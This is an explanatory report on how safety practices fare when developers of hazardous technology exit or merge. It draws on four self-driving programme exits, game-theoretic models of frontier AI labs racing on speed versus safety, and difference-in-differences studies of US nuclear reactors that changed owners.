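# What happens to safety practices when leading technology companies exit or merge

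## How self-driving developers left the market and what they could pass on

The safety practice of a company that builds hazardous technology consists of its safety engineers, failure records, procedures, legal duties, and formal or informal rules about who may stop the work. The company exits when it sells, closes or cancels the business, or folds it into a parent. Another firm may then take over all or part of the safety practice, or no one may. Exits and mergers also leave fewer independent competitors, which is called consolidation, and the remaining companies may respond by taking more care or less.

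Self-driving cars are a useful case because several large developers quit the market within a few years and left a public record. Four big American programmes ended between December 2020 and December 2024, each with between 1,200 and 2,300 staff at the time.

### Four exits

Uber sold its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to the start-up Aurora. The unit had about 1,200 employees and Aurora about 600, according to Chapman and Hull (2020) in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. Uber reported in its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to the US securities regulator, that it invested $400 million in Aurora and expected to own about 26% of it. Employees who moved to Aurora were also to hold shares, which gave them a reason to stay. The unit's chief, Eric Meyhofer, did not join Aurora, according to Crowe (2020) in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous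 era*. Uber (2021) told the regulator that the sale closed on 19 January 2021.

Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, found no buyer. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*, reported that it had more than 2,000 workers in July 2022 and closed that October, and that the two carmakers offered jobs to some of them. Ford hired about 550, a little over a quarter, and set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, around them in March 2023 (Ford, 2023).

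Apple never released a car. Gurman (2024) cited unnamed insiders in *Apple pulls the plug on trying to create its own electric car*, reporting that executives had told nearly 2,000 staff the project was over and that many would move to generative AI. Several hundred hardware engineers and car designers had no such assurance.

General Motors owned about 90% of Cruise, which had run a robotaxi service in San Francisco. In *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and combine Cruise's technical teams with its own. Cruise had nearly 2,300 employees at the end of that year. In February 2025 it laid off about half of them, and its chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, left the same week, according to NBC New York's *GM cuts 50% of Cruise staff after ending robotaxi business*.

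| Developer | Form of exit | Recipient | Staff (approx.) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Sale, announced December 2020 | Aurora | 1,200 | Uber's chief executive spoke of faster progress with Aurora; the press reported heavy losses |
| Argo AI | Closure, October 2022 | No buyer; Ford and Volkswagen hired some staff | 2,000 | Profit too far off; no new investors |
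| Apple's car project | Cancellation, February 2024 | Apple's own AI division, for many staff | 2,000 | None in public; insiders cited cost and profit margins |
| Cruise | End of funding, December 2024, then absorption | General Motors | 2,300 | Time and money needed to grow; competition |

The last column should be read with some suspicion, since companies choose what to say about their own exits. General Motors blamed an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". But Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, pointed out that Cruise really had only one major competitor by then, Alphabet's Waymo. Mathews also found it hard to ignore the crash that had taken Cruise's cars off the road a year earlier.

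### Driverless operation and driver assistance

Most of these exits also involved a change of product. Driving automation is usually rated on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains the scale in terms of who drives and who watches the road. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the human is still the driver and must monitor everything. At Level 3 the system drives, and a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

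Driver assistance means Levels 1 and 2. According to *Levels of Automation* (2023), a note from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, driverless operation starts at Level 4, which Cruise, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox were all aiming for in the city. Carmakers also use the term "Level 2+", which is not on NHTSA's scale, for more capable driver assistance.

Ford shifted its investment to lower levels of automation when Argo closed. Fierce Sensors' *Ford winds down Argo AI, drops L4 self-driving capex* quoted the company's view that profitable Level 4 systems were further off than it had thought, and that customers' enthusiasm for Level 2+ and Level 3 justified investing more in them. Latitude's first task was a Level 3 highway system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road and falls between the two categories. Ford now plans to sell such a system by 2028, according to S&P Global's *Ford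 plans to introduce eyes-off Level 3 driver-assistance by 2028* (2026). General Motors turned to Super Cruise, which steers while the driver watches the road. Apple discussed retreating from Level 4 to Level 2+ before it gave up altogether. Aurora was the exception, keeping the driverless goal but putting trucks ahead of passenger cars.

Moving from driverless cars to driver assistance matters for safety because a person at the wheel brings different hazards. Engineers of a driverless car have to make sure it can detect its own faults and stop safely without help. In driver assistance, a large part of the problem is drivers who stop paying attention. Engineers who make this move bring knowledge with them, but some of it will not apply to the new job.

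### Three terms from safety engineering

Safety culture is the shared habits that determine how staff treat risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines it as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety above competing goals. An NRC leaflet lists production, schedule and cost among those goals. Suppose a test driver tells the manager that the brakes feel soft on the morning of a demonstration for investors. The company's safety culture shows in whether the manager cancels the run and how the manager treats the driver afterwards.

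A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes how Aurora builds one. Aurora starts with the broad claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, then divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. When a human operator is aboard, some claims concern how the company hires, trains and certifies operators, and a training record can serve as evidence. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply and others replace them, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a low-risk state after a fault. Aurora therefore keeps a general framework of claims and draws a separate safety case from it for each vehicle and use.

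The third term, safety management system, means a company-wide procedure for finding, recording, deciding on and reviewing risks. Beuse, testifying to Congress for Aurora, described one in which the chief executive is accountable, a review board makes decisions about risk, and every employee can use a reporting channel. For example, an engineer might report that the cars hesitate at a certain kind of junction. An analyst would estimate how often this happens and how badly it could end, the board would decide whether to keep driving there, and somebody would check a month later that the fix worked. The procedure depends on the culture, since a reporting channel is useless if staff are afraid to use it.

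### What can move, and how anyone would know

ITPro's *Aurora announces Safety Case Framework for autonomous vehicles* reports that Aurora's framework covers people, processes and culture as well as the vehicle. To track a safety practice after a company exits, it is more useful to divide the practice into five parts: people, data, written methods, norms and legal duties. Each part can move elsewhere or disappear independently of the others, and each leaves different evidence.

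People are the easiest thing to count, but the number who transferred doesn't show how much safety work continued. A safety engineer may move to the new owner and spend the next two years on lane-keeping features. Better evidence would be how many safety staff were still doing safety work there a year or so later, and whether they could still hold back a release. Ford lists systems and safety engineering among the fields of the 550 people it hired, but doesn't give numbers for each field. At Cruise, about 88% of those who stayed after the February 2025 cuts were in engineering or related jobs, but that figure doesn't show how many were safety engineers.

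Data here means sensor logs, crash and near-miss reports, and the simulated situations engineers use to test new software. A contract that transfers these files proves only that the buyer could use them. Evidence that the buyer's engineers had found a fault in their own software by replaying the seller's near-misses would show much more. Data also becomes outdated. Beuse and Lieu say that Aurora has different safety cases for different sensors, computers and vehicle types. They also say that evidence about the product changes as engineers improve it, while evidence about the development process changes less often. If this is also true of other developers, a buyer with different hardware should be able to use the seller's procedures for longer than its logs.

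Those procedures include written test protocols, lists of hazards, training manuals and the safety case itself. Two companies may have near-identical documents because both copied the same published standards. Beuse and Lieu name several that any developer can adopt, among them UL 4600 for autonomous products and ISO 26262 for faults in vehicle electronics. To show transfer, a document at the new owner would have to contain something specific to the old company, or have a dated revision history that starts before the sale. Ford reports that Latitude's staff reused software development tools and infrastructure when they moved to driver assistance. This is evidence that tools transferred, but it only suggests that safety procedures did. Companies will also drop some methods for good reason. For example, a company that stops building cars that must stop themselves no longer needs the argument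 that they can.

Norms are the hardest to trace. The clearest one concerns who may stop work. At Motional, another self-driving developer, an employee with a safety concern has both the right and the duty to stop work, according to Motional (2021). Under Aurora's *Safety at Scale* (2022), any employee, including engineers and business staff, can request that the fleet stop. The company's safety chief went further, telling Tech Brew (2024) that any employee can ground a fleet "no questions asked", after which a formal process settles the matter. Aurora also measures how staff feel about safety. A written rule is weak evidence of a norm, though. Much stronger evidence would be records of how often people used the rule after a change of owner and what happened to those who did, or a survey of the same people before and after the change.

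The origin of a safety practice is also hard to establish. When Aurora (2020) announced its purchase of Uber's unit, it credited the unit with "a strong safety culture". But Aurora was praising its own purchase, and it was describing habits at Uber before anyone had moved. The 2022 grounding rule shows that a safety norm was in force at Aurora a year after the sale closed, but Aurora said then that it had learned from aviation and industry bodies, and did not mention Uber. The norm could have come from Uber, aviation or industry bodies, or Aurora could have had it from the start.

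Legal duties include holding permits, reporting crashes, carrying out recalls and keeping promises to regulators. Beuse and Lieu explain that federal vehicle-safety requirements apply to every maker, while other federal, state and local rules depend on the kind of operation and the place. A company that gives up robotaxis for driver assistance can therefore lawfully drop some duties. A regulator's record naming the new holder, or a contract in which the buyer takes on the obligation, would prove that a duty had been transferred. A company may also lose the use of a permit well before it exits. California suspended Cruise's licence for driverless operation after the October 2023 crash, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*.

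### Fewer rivals or a new owner

An exit can affect safety in two ways that people often confuse. It removes a competitor, which may change how hard the remaining companies compete. It may also put the business under new control, and the new owner may keep or lose what the old one learned. Studying the first effect requires evidence of how fast the remaining companies launch and how much they test first, while studying the second requires evidence from inside the company that took over. If crashes fell across the industry after a merger, either effect could be the cause.

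The self-driving cases help to distinguish a change of owner from a fall in the number of developers. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020, and Zoox was still competing in robotaxis in December 2024, so only the owner changed. Cruise was close to the opposite case, since there was one fewer robotaxi developer but the majority owner stayed the same. Uber's sale changed both the owner and the number of developers. Apple's cancellation changed neither by much, since the project had no service on the road and went to no new owner.

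These descriptions are a little too simple. Control can change while ownership stays the same. Fortune (2024) reported in May of that year, seven months before the funding ended, that General Motors had moved from a hands-off role to day-to-day involvement in Cruise. Competition may also have intensified even with one company fewer, since Chapman and Hull described the Aurora deal as creating a larger competitor to Waymo. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* expected the industry to shrink to perhaps five or six major companies, as some ran out of cash and bigger ones absorbed others.

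### The selection problem

The self-driving developers that left the market were already in difficulty. A car from Uber's self-driving unit had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the unit had fought a damaging lawsuit from Waymo and was spending roughly $500 million a year, with funds due to run out by the end of 2021. Cruise had the San Francisco crash, regulators accused it of withholding information, and it cost General Motors $1.3 billion in 2024. At Argo and Apple, the reported trouble was money. Ford's finance chief expected to wait more than five years for a return on full self-driving. Companies that exit are therefore not a random sample, which creates what statisticians call a selection problem for anyone comparing safety before and after they leave.

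A developer's exit can lower the industry's average crash rate even if no remaining developer drives more safely. Suppose three developers each drive a million miles a year and have 2, 4 and 9 crashes, an average of 5. If the one with 9 crashes exits, the average for the other two is 3. A company that sells just after an unusually bad year will also tend to look safer under almost any owner, because one unusually bad year is seldom followed by another.

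Money trouble can instead cause a buyer to be blamed for safety losses that came before it, because a unit that is running out of funds may lose safety staff months before a buyer appears. General Motors' exit might change the strength of the remaining rivals, but that strength may also have helped cause the exit, since General Motors named competition as a reason for leaving.

The choice of starting date matters just as much. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Unit Lays Off 900 Workers* (2023) reported that Cruise cut more than 900 of its 3,800 jobs in December 2023, a day after it confirmed the departure of nine leaders. By May 2024 it had a newly appointed chief safety officer. General Motors therefore absorbed a rebuilt organisation at the end of 2024, with some 1,500 fewer people than a year before. The ideal comparison would be a developer that had a similar crash and similar losses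 but kept going under the same owner. The closest case is Cruise itself, which continued preparing to return to the road for about fourteen months after its crash. Changes to its safety staff during that time cannot be counted as effects of the exit.

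## Economic models of rivals, speed and safety

Economists study the effect of fewer competitors mainly with formal models, in which imaginary firms choose how much safety to give up for speed. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. A modeller can then remove one firm, hold everything else constant and recalculate the equilibrium. That is impossible in a real industry, where the number of rivals and the ownership of firms often change together.

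Most of the recent economic models are about frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable general AI systems. In these models, a disaster usually harms every firm, including the careful ones. A self-driving car crash mostly hurts the people nearby and the company responsible, so results about shared disasters apply only partly to self-driving cars.

### How teams trade safety for speed

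*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

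When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety s by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

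When µ and e both equal 1, that gives 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they give less weight to the harm they might do by winning carelessly, while the gain from skimping on safety stays the same.

The number of teams and their enmity enter this formula only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger that cut the number of teams from four to three would not lower the risk if enmity also rose by a third. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and listed joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity.

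They found one exception, which occurs when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With enmity at 0.5 and capability counting for little (µ = 1), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. When capability counts for a lot (µ = 5), the same change lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The risks are already small where the exception applies, so it does little to weaken the general result.

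### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety, which the 2013 model did not include. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first but leaves less for safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

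They also identify a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI, but with more, firms race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. A small example shows why racing can still be rational. Suppose the firm that builds AGI gains 10, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. The expected payoff from winning is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the expected payoff from staying out is −15, so the firm does better by racing.

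Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, saying that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two rival powers. The shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares moving with waiting, so each side's choice depends on its fear of coming second.

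A firm in this position could truthfully warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending heavily to build it. So a company's departure from such a race does not show that it was more worried than the companies that stayed.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, when few firms are in the race, each may spend some of the extra money on safety and so reduce the risk. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The paper itself finds only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

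### What one more month is worth to a lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much the number of labs might matter. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

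The danger takes the form of a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up, so 1% a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. Slowing down has two opposite effects on the total. The lab spends more months exposed to danger, but it also reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. Gan uses V, the value of a month, for the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month only if

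V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a lab marks down a payoff for arriving a month later. It is 0.25% in the main scenario.
- Π (capital pi) is the commercial prize, which goes to one lab only.
- B is the value of a lab's business without the prize. Every lab has this much at stake, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it.
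- π (small pi) is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain.
- κ (kappa) measures how much it helps to be early. It is 0.075 a month in the main scenario, so each month's lead improves a lab's odds against any one rival by about 8%, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

The right-hand side is the level V must reach for a lab to accept a month of delay. Each lab produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that slows down by a month reduces the total by only V/N. It loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of the prize falls. Comparing the reduction with the sum of these losses and multiplying both sides by N gives the formula. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, none would lose ground to the others, and the industry would accept the month of delay whenever V was at least r.

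Gan sets the prize at three times B. For two labs, this makes π 3/5 and the hurdle 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.6 = 5.0% a month. The table shows the same calculation for three and four labs, with the resulting equilibrium for each.

| Labs | π | Nr (% a month) | κ(N − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
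| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under a common rule, the labs would use 0.06% of their compute for capability research, the period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. (The White House accord of September 2026 is not such a rule, because it lets each lab choose its own speed.) Going from four labs to three lowers the risk by only 6 percentage points, while going from three to two lowers it by 22. Four labs already use all the compute they can for capability, so the fourth lab can add little to the risk.

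These probabilities rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The three-lab row is therefore an assumption, and the other two rows show what would follow if it were right. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. Surveys of AI researchers find median risks of 5% to 10%, but no value of κ produces the assumed race when the risk is below about 11.8%.

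The hurdle also depends on how much a lead is worth. With three labs and κ halved, the probability of catastrophe is 49%, slightly lower than with two labs and the original κ. In this scenario, making it less important to be first would reduce the risk about as much as removing a competitor.

Another assumption in the table, which matters more for exits, is that the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. When one of three labs leaves, each remaining lab's share of the hazard rises from a third to half. This separates the effect of rivalry from that of having fewer dangerous projects, but it is an odd way to describe a company closing down.

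Gan therefore also tries fixing the hazard per lab at a third of the original total. The hurdle is then about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each lab's eagerness to race peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises with every lab added, from one to five, because each is a new source of danger. This result comes from one set of inputs, and other inputs could reverse it. Here, much more of the benefit of having fewer labs comes from having fewer sources of danger than in the original version.

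### Pooling resources and removing them

A merger and a closure both reduce the number of firms by one, but they leave the remaining firms with different amounts of resources. Suppose three labs each have 100 units of staff and compute. If one closes and its people leave the field, two labs remain with 100 units each. If one sells itself to a rival, the two remaining labs have 300 units between them.

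In Gan's model, every lab has its own compute, so removing a lab also removes its compute, as a closure would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the industry's total resources fixed when they vary the number of firms, which is closer to a merger. Their result about resources per firm implies that AGI should arrive sooner after a merger than after a closure, because a merger leaves more resources per firm. The merger should also be safer than the closure if the number of remaining firms is below the critical market size, and less safe if it is above.

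Of the four self-driving exits, only Uber's sale to Aurora pooled resources in the race for driverless operation. The other three are better modeled as closures because, although General Motors absorbed Cruise and Ford hired some of Argo's staff, the employees they kept went to work on other kinds of product.

These calculations also treat all the remaining firms as alike, but a merger usually leaves one firm larger than before. One version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which every team knows the others' capabilities, shows how the size of a lead affects safety. The leading team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk.

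The effect on safety therefore depends on which firms merge. A merger that puts the leader further ahead gives it room to be careful. If the second and third firms merge and catch up with the leader, the leader may start cutting corners even though it has one fewer rival. If Aurora became a stronger competitor to Waymo by buying Uber's unit, this version of the model would predict more pressure on Waymo after the sale.

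### The case for more rivals

Not every model favours fewer firms. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before co-writing the paper on the AGI race. In the model, each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the firm win, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. The firm with the loosest restrictions determines the risk for the whole industry. Stricter firms can therefore relax to that level without adding risk, so all firms end up at the same level, which depends entirely on the firm that most wants to win.

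In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two rivals. In one numerical example, firms value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and being stronger helps only moderately. The probability of catastrophe is then 6.7% with two firms, 6.1% with three and 5.2% with four. If strength is ten times as decisive, the figures are 42%, 39% and 35%. In a bigger field, a small increase in strength is less likely to change who wins, so firms have less reason to risk catastrophe for it. The result holds only if firms fear catastrophe at least as much as they want to win, and if they settle on the best available equilibrium, since complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too in this model.

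The disagreement with Gan is mostly about where the danger comes from. If the most reckless firm alone determines the risk, each firm faces the full extra danger of relaxing its own rules, however many rivals it has. If each firm adds a separate hazard, more firms mean more danger. Real technologies probably involve some of both. A crash by one developer's car adds to the industry's total, while the release of a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe. In both models, a single developer has the least reason to hurry, so the dispute is about the effect of going from four firms to three or from three to two.

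In Polborn's model, the effect of an exit also depends on which firm leaves. If the most reckless firm leaves, the others can sustain less risk. If a cautious firm leaves, the most reckless firm still sets the level of risk and has one fewer rival to beat, which makes matters slightly worse.

Two rivals may also restrain each other without merging. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both can slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because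 a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

Competition can also push firms to spend more on safety when accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which lowers its costs and helps it win customers from the others. Agencies that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would spend less, because the group gains nothing when a customer moves from one agency to another. In the model, when products are moderately similar, a given saving is worth 1.3 times as much to a single firm as to a coordinated industry if there are two firms, and twice as much if there are four.

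That result compares competition with coordination, not many firms with few. As the number of agencies rises, each earns less and invests less in safety, while the supplier invests more because it has more customers. Total investment first falls and then rises. The model leaves out catastrophes and depends on someone making firms pay for their accidents. It is still probably a better guide to driver assistance than the AGI models, since a carmaker whose system causes crashes can expect recalls, lawsuits and lost sales.

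In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. They say the model applies to autonomous vehicles as well as AI. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market. Going first is valuable mainly when both products are safe, because a rival with an unsafe product would be out of the market anyway. If each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 49% of the time when the risks are independent and 70% of the time when the products share the same flaws. Similar technology therefore makes a premature release more likely.

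Consolidation could make technology more uniform, for example if a buyer scraps the system it bought and moves everyone onto its own. It could also leave the variety unchanged if the two firms had copied the same design. Choi and colleagues also find that firms sometimes wait too long to release, each hoping to learn from the other's release at no risk to itself. One firm's early release can be useful to the other, and an industry with fewer firms has fewer such releases.

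Removing the last rival would end the race, but the remaining firm might still be careless. In the single-firm version of the same model, the firm releases its product too readily if it is liable for too little of the harm. The right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If the harm is 100 and consumers gain 4 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm should be liable for 20. If it expects to pay only 5, it will take risks that are not worthwhile for society.

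A firm protected from competition might expect to lose very little from an accident, because its customers have nowhere else to go and a government that depends on its service may hesitate to shut it down. But the firm also has a secure business to lose. If B doubles in Gan's three-lab case, the hurdle drops from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month, so the labs race less. Whether protection makes a firm more or less careful depends on whether an accident would threaten its business.

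Regulators also benefit from having several firms, because they can compare them. If one developer reports a sensor fault every thousand miles and two others report one every ten thousand, the regulator knows which company to investigate. With a single developer, the regulator has to judge the figure without a comparison, usually with less technical knowledge than the developer has. Losing that comparison matters less if the regulator can run its own tests or look at foreign companies.

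A merger between two of the few employers in a specialised field also weakens the bargaining position of safety staff. An engineer whose warnings are ignored can threaten to resign, but the threat is much stronger when a competitor is hiring for the same job. With one fewer competitor to move to, staff may be slower to object. None of the models described here includes this effect or the regulator's loss of comparisons. Both are plausible, but their size is unknown.

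### Knowledge lost in a merger

The models are even less informative about what a merger might destroy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger only reduces the number of teams by one, and the remaining teams choose their safety levels again. Firms in Polborn's model have a level of restraint but no staff or experience to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever happens to the firms. Choi and colleagues compare competition with what two firms would do to maximise joint profit, which amounts to a merger in which nothing is lost. The abstract of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper mentions no such loss either.

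Tsoy comes closest to describing imperfect transfer, but between a supplier and its customers. The supplier's safety data is less useful to a business than data the business collects itself, because their tasks differ. The formula therefore raises the quantity of supplier data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, 10,000 of the supplier's examples are about as useful as 100 of the business's own. The same approach could describe a buyer whose sensors differ from those of the company it acquired, so that the acquired data is only as useful as a much smaller amount of the buyer's own.

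Gan's model includes a stock of safety knowledge, which grows with research and lowers the hazard at every later stage. A year's research at the normal rate cuts later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. But labs appear and disappear in the model without any loss of knowledge, so its results for two, three and four labs measure only the effect of rivalry.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much lost safety research would cancel the benefit of having fewer rivals. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, equivalent to a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.39 to about 0.76. Suppose the merged lab, which now produces half the remaining hazard, starts the takeoff period with less safety knowledge than the model assumes. Its hazard would have to be about 2.7 times as high to bring the total back to 1.39, which corresponds to losing roughly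 eleven months of safety research. Going from four labs to three brings a smaller benefit, and a loss of about six months would cancel it.

This estimate depends on all of the scenario's assumptions and also holds the labs' speed constant. A lab that knew what it had lost would have a reason to slow down, but if the only people who remembered why a test existed had left, it might not know. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower progress on safety also makes racing more likely, so a merger that disrupted safety research could bring back some of the pressure to race that it was meant to remove.

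A merger can also lower the hazard in this calculation. If the two firms knew different things and the buyer kept both sets of knowledge, the merged lab might start six months ahead in safety knowledge, and its hazard would be about 40% lower. The models give no reason to expect a gain rather than a loss, so the case for any particular merger depends on what the buyer keeps.

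## Statistical studies of safety after mergers and ownership changes

Nuclear power and hospitals have far better safety data than self-driving cars or AI. Nuclear plants and hospitals have public records of failures, and enough of them have changed owners for researchers to estimate the average effects on safety. The best studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time at sites that changed owners with the change at sites that did not.

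### Nuclear reactors under new owners

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear reactors, and most owned only one or two. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2011) report that the three largest companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity by 2011. They link these changes to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for shorter periods.

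Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the change in safety at sold reactors with the change at unsold ones over the same years. This method accounts for better equipment or stricter rules that might have made every reactor safer, and for safety differences that existed before the sales, since utilities may have sold their best plants.

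The method combines the two comparisons. Suppose the sold reactors went from 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year to 0.5, while the unsold ones went from 1.2 to 0.9. Shutdowns fell by 0.5 at the sold reactors and by 0.3 at the others, so the estimated effect of a sale is 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. Subtracting one change from the other removes the difference in starting points and the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

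This comparison works only if the sold and unsold reactors would have changed by the same amount without the sales. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If the sold reactors were already improving faster, the estimated effect of the sales would include improvement that would have happened anyway.

After the change of owner, the sold reactors had fewer fires, the regulator took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also had fewer "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. Hausman described the estimates as noisy because such events are rare. In the abstract for a 2013 seminar, Hausman reported no evidence of deterioration, an improvement on some measures, and a substantial improvement for a given amount of power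 generated. The published paper concluded more simply that safety improved.

The finding that safety did not get worse has held up better than the finding that it improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the method and data, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Because the median sale took place in 2001, a benefit that depends on those two years could reflect a slow improvement in management or chance. Hausman (2019) responded in the same journal in *Comment*. Neither side found that safety had got worse, even though the reactors were producing more power.

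Counts of unsafe events also depend on what staff choose to report. Bizet (2017) studied French reactors and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not affect how much care they took. A new owner who encourages reporting could therefore make a plant look more dangerous. An emergency shutdown is hard to hide, but an owner keen on output could lower the number of shutdowns by keeping a reactor running when its safety is in doubt. The fall in fires is harder to explain that way.

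Hausman attributed the results to the cost of a shutdown. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a large profit each day it is closed. For example, if a plant made a profit of $1 million a day and had a 20% chance each year of a fault that closed it for 60 days, maintenance that halved this chance would save an average of $6 million a year in lost profit. The owner would gain by spending anything less than that on the maintenance. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less reason to spend the money.

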